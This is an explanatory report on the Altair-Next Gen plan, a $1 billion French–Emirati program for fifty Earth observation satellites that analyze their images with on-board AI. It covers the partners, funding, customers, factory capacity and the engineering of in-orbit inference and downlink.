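# The $1 billion Europe–UAE plan for an orbital AI data center (Altair-Next Gen)

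## What was announced in Paris, and who is behind it

On September 9, 2026, at the International Space Summit in Paris, the Abu Dhabi investor Marlan Space and the satellite company Loft Orbital signed a plan for Altair-Next Gen, a $1 billion program to build Earth observation satellites that run artificial intelligence (AI) models on board. French President Emmanuel Macron attended the signing. The initial phase has fifty satellites. They would use these models to analyze their images of the ground in orbit and send down an alert instead of the images.

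The French foreign ministry had scheduled the summit for September 9 and 10. Macron used it to call for an "independent" Europe in space, Corbet (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *'There's a lot at stake'*. The American company SpaceX stayed away. A French-Emirati program suited that theme, although two of the participating companies are American.

Hoban (2026) set out the partners' promises in *World's Largest AI Infrastructure in Space announced by the president*, a press release for Orbitworks, which is to build the satellites. The fleet would carry radar, optical and other sensors and serve French, European and Emirati government users as well as commercial customers. Users would get alerts "within seconds", whereas conventional systems deliver data hours later. The partners argued that with fifty satellites, one is always close to wherever something is happening, so observation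 becomes permanent instead of periodic. The first uses they list are tracking ships, detecting wildfires, responding to disasters, and guarding ports and other critical infrastructure.

Customers would use the satellites through what the partners call an AI application store. They would choose a model from one of several providers and run it on satellites shared with other customers, much as businesses rent time on the same cloud computers.

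### What an observation satellite does

An Earth observation satellite carries one or more sensors pointed at the ground. An optical camera records reflected sunlight, so it is of little use at night or through cloud. Radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Thermal infrared sensors measure heat. Hyperspectral sensors split light into many narrow bands, which helps distinguish materials that look alike in an ordinary photograph. Radio-frequency receivers pick up transmissions, such as those from ships.

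Most of these satellites fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the surface. The first Altair satellites are meant to orbit at 500 km, according to The National's *UAE launches first homegrown satellite and plans to sell it* (2026). At that height a satellite circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and covers roughly seven kilometers of ground every second. It is close enough to record fine detail, but each place stays in range for only a few minutes. Observing a place more often takes more satellites, which is why companies build constellations, groups of satellites operated as one system.

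The same geometry slows down delivery. Suppose a coast guard wants to know whether a ship is in a certain bay. It sends a request to the satellite operator, a step called tasking. The operator schedules the request and transmits commands to a satellite (the uplink) when one comes within range of a ground antenna. The satellite takes the image when it passes over the bay and stores it until it comes within range of an antenna again and can send the image down (the downlink). From 500 km, even a pass straight over the antenna lasts less than twelve minutes from horizon to horizon, and image files are large. On the ground, software corrects the image and matches it to a map before an analyst or a program looks for the ship.

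Each of these steps can involve a wait, and the waits add up to the "hours later" the partners describe. The total time depends a good deal on how many antennas an operator has and how urgently it treats the request. BlackSky, one of the partners, already sells what it calls "real-time" intelligence from its existing satellites, so the difference from conventional systems is probably smaller than the partners suggest in their release.

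Altair-Next Gen would move the last step, the search for the ship, onto the satellite. In this approach, called on-board processing, a computer next to the sensor analyzes the data before anything is sent to the ground. The model it uses has already been trained on Earth. Running a trained model on new data, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it. The satellite can then send down as little as a position, a time and a description of the object. The operator still needs a radio link at the right moment, but a few lines of text are much easier to send than an image.

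### The companies

Marlan Space describes itself as an investor and operator in space technology. Its chief executive, Hamdullah Mohib, who also heads Orbitworks, signed for the company in Paris. He grew up in refugee camps in Pakistan, worked as an engineer at Intel, and later served as Afghanistan's ambassador in Washington and as national security adviser in Kabul.

On September 8, the day before the signing, the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company (IHC) announced that it was taking 80% of Marlan. Accounts differ on whether the purchase was complete. The National (2026) reported that IHC was "in the process of acquiring" the stake in the parent company, Marlan Holding, and that the purchase still needed regulatory approval. Via Satellite's *Loft Orbital, Marlan Space to Build AI Constellation* treated the purchase as complete, though it also wrongly placed IHC in Dubai.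 The Paris release calls Marlan Space an IHC subsidiary in one paragraph but refers to an "agreement to acquire" in a later one. Loft Orbital had already described Marlan Space as an IHC affiliate in 2024.

Loft Orbital, founded in 2017, has sites in San Francisco, Toulouse, and Golden, Colorado. It flies other people's equipment. A customer supplies a payload, the instrument or computer that does the useful work, and Loft fits it to a standard satellite, arranges the launch and operates the satellite. MaiaSpace (2026) credited the company with more than 25 missions as of July. The Paris release gives totals of more than 100 payloads and 20 AI missions in orbit. One of those was a demonstration with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory of a satellite running a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. A user could task that satellite in plain language, and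 the partners call it a world first. The application store has a forerunner at Loft, which set up a unit in February 2026 to recruit AI partners for a "marketplace of applications" in orbit (Loft Orbital, *Loft Launches Dedicated AI for Space Business Unit*, 2026).

Marlan Space and Loft founded Orbitworks in August 2024 with an initial investment of more than $100 million, aiming to produce up to fifty satellites a year, each weighing about 500 kg. Orbitworks builds and operates satellites at a site in KEZAD, an economic zone in Abu Dhabi. The factory is currently designed for ten satellites a year, with room to expand to fifty, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi-based space company plans massive $1 billion satellite network*. The two companies that signed in Paris therefore also co-own the manufacturer that will get much of the work.

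The other three named partners come from outside this group. Mistral, a French AI developer, is to supply models that run on the satellites, let users give instructions in ordinary language and power services in the application store. It is the only AI developer the partners named in Paris, and they did not say which of its models would fly. Mistral is known for its open-weight models, which others can download and run on their own machines. This matters in orbit because a satellite that is out of contact cannot send a question to a company's servers. Airbus (2026) had already announced a partnership with Mistral in May, and one possible project was to run AI models on spacecraft and aircraft.

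BlackSky, an American company listed in New York, operates its own imaging satellites. BlackSky (2026) called itself the program's exclusive provider of very high-resolution optical satellites, which will be its Gen-3 model. It did not say how many it would provide, but promised further details later in the year. It is unclear who will build which satellites. According to the Paris release, Orbitworks will produce "the satellites" in Abu Dhabi, with no exception mentioned for BlackSky's, yet BlackSky counts its own satellites among the fifty. BlackSky is also to invest in France as part of the arrangement, according to Gulf Industry's *Marlan Space, Loft Orbital to invest $1bn on Altair-Next Gen*, which carried the Emirates News Agency's report.

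MaiaSpace, a subsidiary of the European rocket maker ArianeGroup, is developing a partly reusable launcher that can lift up to four tonnes into low Earth orbit. It will become the program's "preferred launch partner" only once its rocket is commercially available. Loft signed a launch agreement with MaiaSpace two months before the announcement, but its missions start in 2028, so the first Altair satellites will have to fly on another rocket. The partners said in Paris that they would name more European aerospace and AI companies before the end of 2026.

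### How ten satellites became fifty

When Orbitworks was founded in 2024, it had already secured components for the ten satellites it planned, and Loft thought the first might launch as early as the first quarter of 2026. In 2025 Orbitworks announced the constellation under the name Altair, after a 1975 personal computer for which Microsoft wrote a version of the programming language Basic. Mohib told The National that satellites should become as simple to use as Basic made the computer, and spoke of an "App Store moment" for the industry. The company expected to have ten satellites in orbit by 2027, which would let it image a given place every three hours instead of once a day.

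The first big European customer came on April 30, 2026, when Loft Orbital's *Loft Signs Strategic Contract with CNES* (2026) announced a multi-year contract with CNES, the French space agency. The contract is worth up to "tens of millions of euros" and gives access to a constellation of ten observation satellites. CNES signed on behalf of the French ministries of defence, security and the environment. The announcement does not name Altair, but the number of satellites and the launch date match, and in August Semafor's *UAE’s space industry expands with more private satellites* (2026) reported that Orbitworks had sold CNES capacity on Altair.

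That contract also gives the best description of the ten satellites. Each carries a mix of optical, thermal infrared, hyperspectral and radio-frequency sensors, along with processors that can filter data and detect changes. The description does not include radar, the first sensor listed in the Paris release. The design has also changed from ten satellites that each carry several sensors to a fleet of fifty, which Mohib described as "groups with different capabilities working as one system". Enlarging Altair thus means adding new kinds of satellite, some from another manufacturer, and making them work together.

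The larger numbers were reported well before the summit. By May 2026, Khaleej Times was reporting a $1 billion network and Mohib's confirmation of forty more satellites within five years. SceneNow (2026) added these to the first ten for a total of fifty, and reported that Orbitworks was exploring funding from Abu Dhabi and French government entities. The Paris announcement, which a president witnessed, added a French company to hold the satellites, a list of partners and a new name.

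The May reports also help show that the fifty satellites almost certainly include the original ten, although the new name has made this unclear. Via Satellite described the program as an expansion of Altair from ten satellites to fifty, and the Paris release describes the factory as scaling "from ten satellites to fifty", with the first ten already in production. Mohib nonetheless spoke of "Altair and Altair-Next Gen" as if they were separate. Counting the original ten toward the fifty leaves forty to build beyond the original plan.

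The expected delivery time also changed during 2026. In April Loft's chief executive, Pierre-Damien Vaujour, hoped for satellites that would ultimately deliver intelligence "in minutes". In June The National wrote that customers would have results within minutes of giving a command. By September the promise was seconds. These times may well be measured from different starting points, since results take longer counted from the customer's request than from when the satellite has taken its image. The partners did not say in Paris which starting point they meant.

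By then the first satellite, Altair-1, was close to launch. An Emirates plane had carried it to Los Angeles in August, and it launched on October 2, according to The National's *First UAE-built commercial satellite completes historic launch in major step forward* (2026). Orbitworks planned to launch the other nine over the following year.

### From "satellite infrastructure" to "orbital data center"

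The Orbitworks release and Loft Orbital's *$1 Billion Program Will Build the World's Largest AI Satellite Infrastructure* (2026) both use a version of the phrase "AI satellite infrastructure" for what the partners are building. The phrase is vague, but the word "satellite" ties it to machines that observe the Earth.

Nineteen days later, the technology site TechRadar used different terms in its headline. Amir (2026), in *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center*, described fifty connected "computers" and a central "LLM store" where users select an open-source model to run on data from the satellites' sensors. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The quotation marks around both terms are TechRadar's and suggest some caution. The summary line under the headline refers more plainly to fifty "AI-equipped Earth observation satellites"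 and a marketplace for models.

Nearly every term in that headline differs slightly from the announcement. The partners' application store could hold any kind of AI model, including small programs that only find ships, which are not language models. The partners promised models from "several providers" but did not say that all of them would be open. "Open source" is also a stricter term than "open-weight", since it normally requires more than the finished weights, such as the code behind the model and a license that lets anyone use and change it. "Europe" is a loose description too, because the signatories were two companies, the country hosting the investment is France, and other European governments are mentioned only as possible users. The Emirates News Agency's account does not use the words "data center".

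The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explained in April that the idea of putting computing power in space at first concerned processing observation data in orbit and supporting space missions. It then grew quickly into proposals for AI data centers in orbit that would serve users on the ground and draw on abundant solar energy. SpaceX, which has asked for permission to launch a million satellites, and Google, with its Suncatcher project, are pursuing this larger version. Altair-Next Gen, as its partners describe it, belongs to the older and smaller one. The term "orbital data center" is now used for both, which may be why a journalist would apply it to Altair-Next Gen.

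The popular description of the program combines several ideas: a billion dollars, processing in orbit, a connected fleet, a store for models, a data center, joint European and Emirati control, and alerts sent without images. For each, it matters whether the partners have announced it, signed a contract for it or put it into orbit. These stages are easiest to confuse when it comes to the money.

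## The $1 billion and what has been delivered so far

The partners and the press have between them described the $1 billion for Altair-Next Gen as an investment, a contract and a program budget. An investment is capital put into a venture in return for a share of it. A contract obliges one side to deliver something and the other to pay for it, usually in installments as the work passes agreed milestones. A program budget is an estimate of what the whole undertaking will cost over several years, and it may include money that nobody has promised yet.

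### Investment, contract or budget

In the Orbitworks release, Hoban said a consortium led by Marlan Space and Loft Orbital will invest $1 billion in France. Hoban called what the two companies signed in front of Macron a "plan", which leaves unclear how far it binds them. Loft Orbital used the looser phrase "$1 Billion Program" in the heading of its own announcement.

The French outlet Boursorama's *Espace* (2026), published on the morning of the signing, reported that Loft had announced a $1 billion contract with Marlan Space to launch fifty satellites. Four days later, Sommazi's *Loft Orbital signe un contrat pour la fabrication de satellites dotés d'IA* (2026) reported a lucrative contract between the same two companies to make the satellites rather than launch them. In the trade press, the headline of SatNews' *Loft Orbital and Marlan Space Award $1 Billion Contract* (2026) has the two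 companies awarding the contract together, so the recipient would have to be another company, presumably Orbitworks. Loft is therefore an investor according to the release, the seller according to the French reports and a buyer according to the trade press.

Pixel Magazine's *Constelação Altair* (2026), a Portuguese roundup of the coverage, adds three accounts at second hand. It cites Sifted, which covers European startups, for a $1 billion contract between Marlan and Loft. It cites Bloomberg for a consortium that intends to invest that amount, and the industry publication Space Intel Report for the claim that the money comes from Abu Dhabi's Royal Group. If the roundup reports it correctly, Bloomberg's version is the most cautious, because it describes an intention rather than a commitment. The roundup is not fully reliable, since it names BlackSky as the supplier of the satellites, although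 Orbitworks is to produce most or all of them.

These accounts could be compatible. Investors could put $1 billion into the French company that will hold the satellites, and that company could spend it on satellites and services from Loft and Orbitworks. The program's budget would then be $1 billion, and adding the investment to the contracts would count the same money twice. This would also explain how an "investment in France" can pay for satellites built in Abu Dhabi. But this structure is only a guess, because the partners did not describe one in Paris or say how much of the money would be spent in France. Until they do, "program budget" is the safest reading, because it holds whether or not anyone has committed the full amount.

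### Who would pay

The claim about Royal Group fits what other outlets have reported about Marlan's owners. Khaleej Times wrote in May that Royal Group backs Marlan Space and is the private office of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. He also chairs ADIA, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, and International Holding Company (IHC), which is buying 80% of Marlan. But Royal Group's backing of Marlan doesn't show that it has promised a billion dollars to one of the company's programs, and the partners did not name Royal Group in Paris. They credited the Emirati side only with "capital."

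Amir called the consortium "UAE-financed, France-anchored", which is probably right about where most of the money would come from. Pixel Magazine concluded that sovereign capital from the Gulf is funding the project, but "sovereign" goes beyond the evidence, because a sheikh's private office is not a state fund, even when the same man chairs both.

Martin (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s Orbitworks plans $1 billion spend on satellite expansion*, reported on April 30 that Orbitworks was still exploring its financing options. The partners may have secured the financing by September, but they did not announce that they had or say what each would contribute. For instance, BlackSky has promised to invest in France as part of its role, but it is unclear whether that money is included in the $1 billion.

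### What September added to the April plan

Martin's article was also the first report of the $1 billion, five-year plan for fifty satellites. It appeared more than four months before the summit, on the day Loft announced its contract with the French space agency, CNES.

The name and the list of partners had changed by September, and so had the investor. In April it was Orbitworks, an Abu Dhabi manufacturer expanding its own network. In September it was a consortium led by Orbitworks' two parent companies, and the investment was now "in France". The timetable had also become vaguer. Tbreak, a Gulf technology site, pointed out that the partners gave no detailed launch schedule for the full constellation.

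The price stayed at $1 billion even though the fleet now included radar and BlackSky's very high-resolution satellites, neither of which was in the April report. A detailed costing would probably have changed at least a little, so the $1 billion looks more like a round figure for the plan's intended scale than a total of itemized costs.

### What a billion dollars would cover

If the $1 billion goes almost entirely to the fifty satellites, it comes to about $20 million each. If Orbitworks has already paid for the first ten and the billion is only for the other forty, the figure is $25 million. If the billion includes the roughly $200 million Orbitworks has invested in its factory, about $800 million remains for the fifty satellites, or about $16 million each.

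An earlier Loft deal helps show whether these figures are reasonable. The Canadian company EarthDaily hired Loft to build, launch and operate its observation satellites for $150 million, according to Segal's (2025) company profile, *Loft Orbital*. Exterra JSC's *Six-Satellite Launch to Accelerate EarthDaily’s Earth Observation Constellation* reported that the constellation has ten satellites, so the price was about $15 million per satellite, including launch and operation. A budget of $20 million each is thus in the right range for a fleet of this kind, and could well cover launch. The comparison is rough because EarthDaily's satellites all do much the same job, whereas Altair-Next Gen mixes several kinds. Its average could include both cheap satellites with small cameras and expensive ones with radar.

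The partners have not published the cost of launches, ground stations, staff or software, or said how many years of operation the $1 billion would cover. Satellites in low orbit wear out, and The Express Tribune reported that the Altair satellites should work for up to eight years. If each lasts eight years, keeping fifty in service means replacing about six a year. At $15 million to $20 million each, that would cost roughly $94 million to $125 million annually. The first replacements would be due around 2034, only a few years after the fleet is complete. To provide the "permanent" observation they promise, the partners would need either revenue on that scale or an investor willing to keep paying.

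They have not published any revenue forecast.

### Which satellites make up the fifty

The fifty satellites include the first ten Altair satellites. Martin's figures from April confirm this, because one launch in 2026, nine in 2027 and forty later add up to fifty.

The first ten satellites are Orbitworks' own multi-sensor design, so BlackSky's must be among the remaining forty. The number of BlackSky satellites is still undisclosed. Any that BlackSky builds itself will reduce the number built at the factory in Abu Dhabi.

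| Satellites | Number | Stage in October 2026 | Published date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altair-1 | 1 | Launched | October 2, 2026 |
| Rest of the first Altair constellation | 9 | In production in Abu Dhabi | 2027 |
| Expansion, including BlackSky's Gen-3 satellites | 40 | Announced | Within five years, according to the April plan |

### The factory

When Orbitworks' factory opened in November 2025, Advanced Television's *Orbitworks opens in Abu Dhabi* (2025) gave its capacity as fifty satellites a year, the number its founders had aimed for. By April 2026, Martin put it at ten a year, with fifty as a later possibility. The latest figure is the most believable because Martin distinguishes the factory's current capacity from what it could reach after an expansion.

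Ten satellites a year is nearly enough for this program. Forty-nine remain after Altair-1, and if the five years run from April 2026, Orbitworks and BlackSky have about four and a half years from the first launch to put them in orbit, or roughly eleven a year. The factory would have fewer to build if BlackSky builds some of them. Orbitworks would need the larger capacity only if it wins orders from other customers, which Mohib has said is the goal.

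The factory has yet to show that it can sustain even ten satellites a year. In the eleven months between its opening and the October launch, one satellite reached orbit. A slow start is normal because engineers learn the work on the first satellite off a new line, so the next nine will be a better test. Technicians at the site assemble, integrate and test parts that may come from elsewhere. The Express Tribune reported that the satellites use Loft's Longbow platform, which derives from an Airbus design. A faster pace will therefore depend on Orbitworks' suppliers as well as its own floor space.

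### One satellite in orbit

Altair-1 launched on October 2, The National reported that day. The launch was at least six months later than Loft had once hoped, but it met the fourth-quarter target for a first satellite in the CNES contract.

After separating from the rocket, a satellite has to deploy its solar panels, make contact with the ground and stabilize itself. Operators then switch on and calibrate the instruments one by one, a phase called commissioning that commonly takes weeks or months. The launch-day reports came too early to establish whether Altair-1 had completed any of these steps, so they are evidence only of the launch. A published image would show that the cameras work. An alert that the satellite computed on board, together with the time a user received it, would be the first evidence of the service the partners are selling.

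The next nine satellites will have to fly on a rocket other than Maia, the MaiaSpace launcher that the program prefers. Maia was not yet commercially available when the partners signed in September, according to Aletihad's *UAE’s Marlan Space leads $1 billion project to build 50 AI-enabled satellites* (2026). In early July, MaiaSpace had just broken ground on its factory in Vernon, northwest of Paris. The satellite operator Eutelsat is due to begin flying on Maia in 2027, according to Milbank's *January 2026 Space Business Review* (2026), and Loft's own missions start a year later. New rockets often arrive late and fail on early flights, so a program that needs to put about eleven satellites in orbit each year would be wise to keep another launcher in reserve.

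Maia could carry a good part of the expansion if it arrives on time. With a maximum payload of four tonnes, one rocket could carry eight satellites of about 500 kg by weight alone, and five launches could carry forty. In practice, forty satellites would take more launches, because the payload depends on the orbit and on whether MaiaSpace recovers the rocket for reuse, and because a constellation meant to watch the whole Earth has to spread its satellites over several orbits. MaiaSpace aims for around twenty launches a year by the early 2030s and had already filled more than half of its schedule for the first three years of operation. Neither the July agreement with Loft nor the September announcement included a published number of launches for Altair-Next Gen.

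### Who has signed up as a customer

Two customers are known by name, and both bought into the first ten satellites.

The larger known commitment is the CNES contract. Accounts differ on what the agency is buying. Martin described an agreement to manufacture and launch satellites, while Semafor later reported a sale of capacity. Loft Orbital, which announced the contract as its own, wrote of both "deployment" and "access". CNES is very probably paying to use satellites that somebody else owns, because the price seems too low to buy them. The contract is worth "tens of millions of euros", which means at most €99 million, or about $108 million at the exchange rate of the time. Ten satellites at $15 million each would cost $150 million.

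Some of that money will go toward a ground system rather than satellites. Loft signed the contract in partnership with Magellium Artal Group, a French company that will develop and run the system, which French institutions will use to receive and process the data. The contract falls under France 2030, the French government's investment plan for industry and technology, so the French state is already supporting the project as a buyer, whether or not it also becomes an investor.

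The second customer is the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, which finances projects in other countries on behalf of the emirate's government. Al Bayan's *"أبوظبي للتنمية" يطلق أول قمر صناعي بسعة مخصصة له ضمن كوكبة "الطائر"* (2026) reports that the fund announced on the day of the launch that it had dedicated capacity on the ten-satellite constellation. Once the capacity is in operation, the fund expects to direct the satellites to take images and to receive the data through Orbitworks' secure online platform. It wants to use the images to check progress on the roads, power plants and other works it has paid for, without relying on reports from the countries concerned. The fund did not disclose a price.

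Monitoring building sites is a sensible use for observation satellites, but the sites change over weeks, so it doesn't require alerts within seconds. The fund's order is therefore better evidence of demand for images than of demand for the fast on-board analysis that sets Altair-Next Gen apart.

Hoban mentioned other commercial and government customers in France and the UAE, which may be substantial, but did not name them. The two named customers are public bodies, one from each of the two countries behind the program. At its maximum value, the CNES contract would pay for about one year of replacement satellites once all fifty are flying. The published terms of the two deals do not cover the other forty satellites, so the investors in the expansion are, for now, building them without a named customer.

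## How a satellite analyzes its own images

The partners are relying on processing images on board to win more customers for the fifty satellites. This would let each satellite "transmit the event, not the raw imagery", in Hoban's words. One satellite can do this without the rest of the fleet, so Altair-1 could soon show how well it works. Altair-1 launched from California on a SpaceX rocket, and operators picked up its signal and began commissioning it the same day, according to Emarat Al Youm's *انطلاق «الطائر-1» أول قمر صناعي إماراتي تجاري لرصد الأرض* (2026).

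### From image to message

Suppose again that a coast guard is looking for a ship in a bay, and a satellite photographs an area ten kilometers on each side. If each pixel covers a square half a meter wide, the image is 20,000 pixels wide and 20,000 high, or 400 million pixels in all. The camera records each pixel's brightness in several bands of color.

Software then corrects the image for uneven sensitivity across the camera's detector and for slight misalignment between the color bands, which occurs because the satellite moves while the camera records them. On the ground, operators also remove the effects of haze and terrain. Engineers keep corrections in orbit to a minimum because each one takes time and power. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes ship detection that runs directly on raw imagery.

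The computer then cuts the image into tiles, because a neural network, the kind of AI model that analyzes the image, usually takes inputs of one fixed size, much smaller than a whole satellite image. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (Foulon, Ramos Medina et al., 2026) describes software that uses tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The coast guard's image would need 400 of them. The edge of a tile can cut a ship in the image in two, so engineers often overlap the tiles, even though the computer then analyzes some pixels twice.

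The model then runs on each tile, a step called inference. For ships, a detection model draws a box around each object it detects and gives it a confidence score. For fires or clouds, a segmentation model labels every pixel, because the user wants the outline. Another program combines the results from all tiles into one list or map.

At this point the computer has the ship's position only in pixels. To convert that into latitude and longitude, it needs the satellite's position, the camera's direction and the exact time of the image. The small satellite platform in General Atomics' *GA 150* holds steady to within 0.03 degrees. From 500 km up, an unnoticed error of that size would shift the ship's calculated position by about 260 meters. The satellite in Albedo's *Versatile Systems Purpose-Built for VLEO* points to within 0.002 degrees, which would be about 17 meters from the same height. A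 clock error of a hundredth of a second adds another 70 meters. An error of 260 meters hardly matters on the open sea, but in a crowded port it could put the alert on the wrong ship.

The last step is to write the message. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues, 2026) fits one detection into nine bytes: the corners of the box, the type of object, the score and the number of the tile. With coordinates, a time and some identifying information added, a single alert is still well under a kilobyte. For aircraft, *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) allows a few kilobytes.

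### How long the analysis takes

Foulon and colleagues, most of whom work at the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, timed these steps on a test board on the ground, with wildfires as their main example. A batch of six tiles at first took 461 milliseconds. The neural network took only 73 of those, and most of the rest was spent converting numbers to and from the network's format. The team replaced these calculations with tables of precomputed answers, which cut the total to 109 milliseconds. At that rate, about 58 million pixels a second, the coast guard's image would take roughly seven seconds. A ship detector might be slower, because the wildfire model is very small.

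The board was also accurate. To save memory and power, the engineers stored the network's numbers as 8-bit integers, which are less precise than the numbers used in training. This technique, called quantization, can make a model much less accurate, but here the F1 score fell only from 95.1% to 94.7%. An F1 score combines the share of marked pixels that are on fire with the share of burning pixels that the model finds. The result depended on how the engineers scaled the incoming image data. With another common scaling method, the quantized model's score fell to 0.2%.

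On a working satellite, several programs share the computer. A program called an orchestrator starts each one, assigns it memory and keeps it from interfering with the others. When Foulon and colleagues ran their steps under an orchestrator called ORCHIDE, an image of about six million pixels took between 56 and 190 seconds on average, compared with a tenth of a second before. Even at the fastest of these rates, the coast guard's image would take about an hour.

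Much of this delay is probably avoidable. The team had not optimized the programs for cutting and reassembling the image, the AI chip sat on a separate machine, and starting each program took a long time. Larger jobs would also spread the start-up time over more pixels. But Altair-Next Gen is meant to run models from several providers on shared satellites, so it will need an orchestrator. Loft has its own software for running customers' applications in orbit, which may be much faster. Meeting the partners' promise of alerts "within seconds" depends at least as much on that software as on the AI models.

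### The equipment on an Altair satellite

The first ten satellites use Loft's Longbow as their platform, or bus, which supplies power, steering and communications to the payload. The Longbow weighs 235 kg and can carry up to 85 kg of payload, according to SatNow's *Loft Orbital Adds 10 Airbus Longbow Satellites and Apex Nova Platform*. Even if the 235 kg excludes the payload, an Altair satellite would weigh at most 320 kg, well below the roughly 500 kg that Orbitworks' founders planned in 2024.

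The Longbow platform carries little technical risk. More than 600 satellites based on the same Airbus design are in orbit, and Loft Orbital's *YAM-8* (2025) reported that the first Longbow launched in March 2025 and reached its working orbit, at about 540 km, by May. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, helped pay to adapt the design before CNES bought access to the constellation. ESA's *GSTP co-funds development for new Loft Orbital satellite platform* (2025) says the platform can support computing for AI applications.

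World Satellite Business Week's *Orbitworks* lists five sensors in the payload: optical, shortwave infrared, thermal, hyperspectral and radio-frequency. The optical camera can show details smaller than a meter, according to Arabian Business' *UAE's Orbitworks unveils AI-powered Altair satellite fleet to boost sovereign space capabilities*. The sensors and the computer have to share 85 kg, so each sensor must be fairly compact.

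Alex Greenberg, Loft's chief operating officer, described onboard applications for "real-time detection" in SpaceNews' *Loft Orbital expands into full-service constellation deals*. The design is meant to combine images, heat and radio signals. For instance, software could compare a camera image with radio data to find a ship that is not broadcasting its position.

The shortwave infrared sensor should be especially useful for detecting wildfires. It measures light with wavelengths somewhat longer than the eye can see, which active fires emit strongly. In a small experiment with 183 image patches, Foulon and colleagues trained one model on the three visible bands and another on blue light plus two shortwave infrared bands. The visible-light model detected about 20% of the burning pixels, while the model with infrared data detected about 91%. A satellite with only an ordinary color camera would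 therefore detect fires poorly, no matter how good its processor was.

That processor is an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Orbitworks says it is among the first constellation operators to use such powerful computing on board, according to The National, but it has not named the model. Loft's earlier satellites give some idea of what is practical. Flaherty's *AI-enabled GPU hardware in orbit* reports that the computer on YAM-6 has 256 GPU cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, weighs 402 grams and uses at most 25 watts. A later satellite, YAM-9, carries four networked computers with different processors. Loft Orbital says that together they deliver nearly four times the performance of earlier commercial AI processors in space.

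The published descriptions of Altair do not include a figure for its power supply. Loft advertises an average of one kilowatt for a much heavier platform, the 600 kg Nova. General Atomics' smaller platform averages up to 180 watts. A few hundred watts is therefore a reasonable guess for the Longbow, and the sensors, radios and computer must share it.

### Radiation, heat and limited power

Radiation in orbit can make a commercial chip fail. A single charged particle can flip a bit in memory, which may crash a program or, worse, change a result without anyone noticing. A particle can also trigger a surge of current that destroys the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Over several years, the accumulated radiation dose also degrades the chip.

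Radiation-resistant processors are usually slower and more expensive than the latest commercial ones. Many companies therefore use a commercial chip and protect the system around it with shielding, memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, and circuits that restart the computer after a fault. The computer on YAM-6 has error-correcting memory. Futurum's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight* describes how such measures turned a "highly susceptible" NVIDIA chip into a system that can last five years in orbit. Altair satellites have a planned life of up to eight years, so their computers may have to last longer.

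A satellite has no air around it to carry heat away, so the heat has to travel through its structure to a radiator, which emits it into space as infrared light. At room temperature, a square meter of good radiator emits roughly 400 watts. The board that Foulon and colleagues tested draws 40 watts at its peak, so it would need about a tenth of a square meter of radiator, plus some extra to offset warmth from the Sun and the Earth. That is manageable, but a platform's total cooling capacity is limited. General Atomics' platform can supply 300 watts at its peak but shed only 240 watts of heat, so it cannot run at full power for long.

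Power also varies over each orbit. At 500 km, a satellite can spend up to 36 of every 95 minutes in the Earth's shadow, where it runs on batteries. The test board draws about 30 watts on average, and running the model adds at most about six. Most of the energy goes to keeping the computer on, so an operator short of power would switch it off between batches of images.

### Sending an image or an alert

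The coast guard's image has 400 million pixels. If the camera records four color bands with 12 bits each, the file is about 19 gigabits, or 2.4 gigabytes, before compression. At 300 megabits per second, the maximum rate General Atomics gives for its platform, the satellite needs 64 seconds to send the image but less than a thousandth of a second to send a one-kilobyte alert. It can send nine such images during a ten-minute pass over a ground station.

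For a single urgent image, those 64 seconds are a small part of the delay. An operator with one antenna near a pole can reach the satellite about once per orbit, so a finished result could wait up to 85 minutes for a connection. On-board processing saves the minute of transmission and the time the analysis would have taken on the ground, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a connection. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance* argues that on-board inference cuts the time to a decision from hours or days to fractions of a second, but unless the satellite is in contact at the time, this is true only of the analysis.

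A short message could still save time indirectly, because it can use a much slower link. The General Atomics platform has a second radio, mainly for status reports and commands, that transmits two megabits per second. Sending the full image over it would take two hours and forty minutes of contact, while an alert would take only a few milliseconds. Alerts therefore suit relays through other satellites, which could remove much of the wait.

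Bandwidth becomes the main limit when there are many images. A camera that covers a strip ten kilometers wide and passes over seven kilometers of ground per second records a new scene every 1.4 seconds. In thirteen seconds it would record nine scenes, which is all the radio could send in a ten-minute pass. The on-board computer would also fall behind the camera at seven seconds per scene, but it could catch up during the rest of the orbit, since it could analyze roughly 800 scenes in 95 minutes.

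Faster radios narrow this gap but don't close it. Albedo advertises a speed of more than one gigabit per second, enough to send about 31 scenes in ten minutes, but the camera would record that many in 44 seconds. Compression would also help. On-board processing is therefore most valuable for searching large areas where most images contain nothing of interest, such as the open ocean.

### What satellites have already done

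The basic technique is several years old. ESA's Φsat-1, launched in September 2020, carried a model that recognized clouds so that the satellite would not waste its downlink on useless images. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model took 325 milliseconds to run, used 1.8 watts and reached 92% accuracy, though on a data set from other satellites. Another early satellite, Japan's KITSUNE, carried a wildfire detector on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. Each of these models was trained for one task, whereas Loft's NASA demonstration used a more general vision-language model.

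More recent missions have tried harder tasks. The ship detection in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection* ran on CogniSAT-XE2, a small AI computer from the Irish company Ubotica. The system located each ship on board and sent its detections through a link to another satellite, so it performed nearly all the steps that the Altair partners describe. The American imaging company Planet also analyzes images in orbit, according to NVIDIA's *Space Computing*, but a chip maker's sales page is weak evidence of how well this works.

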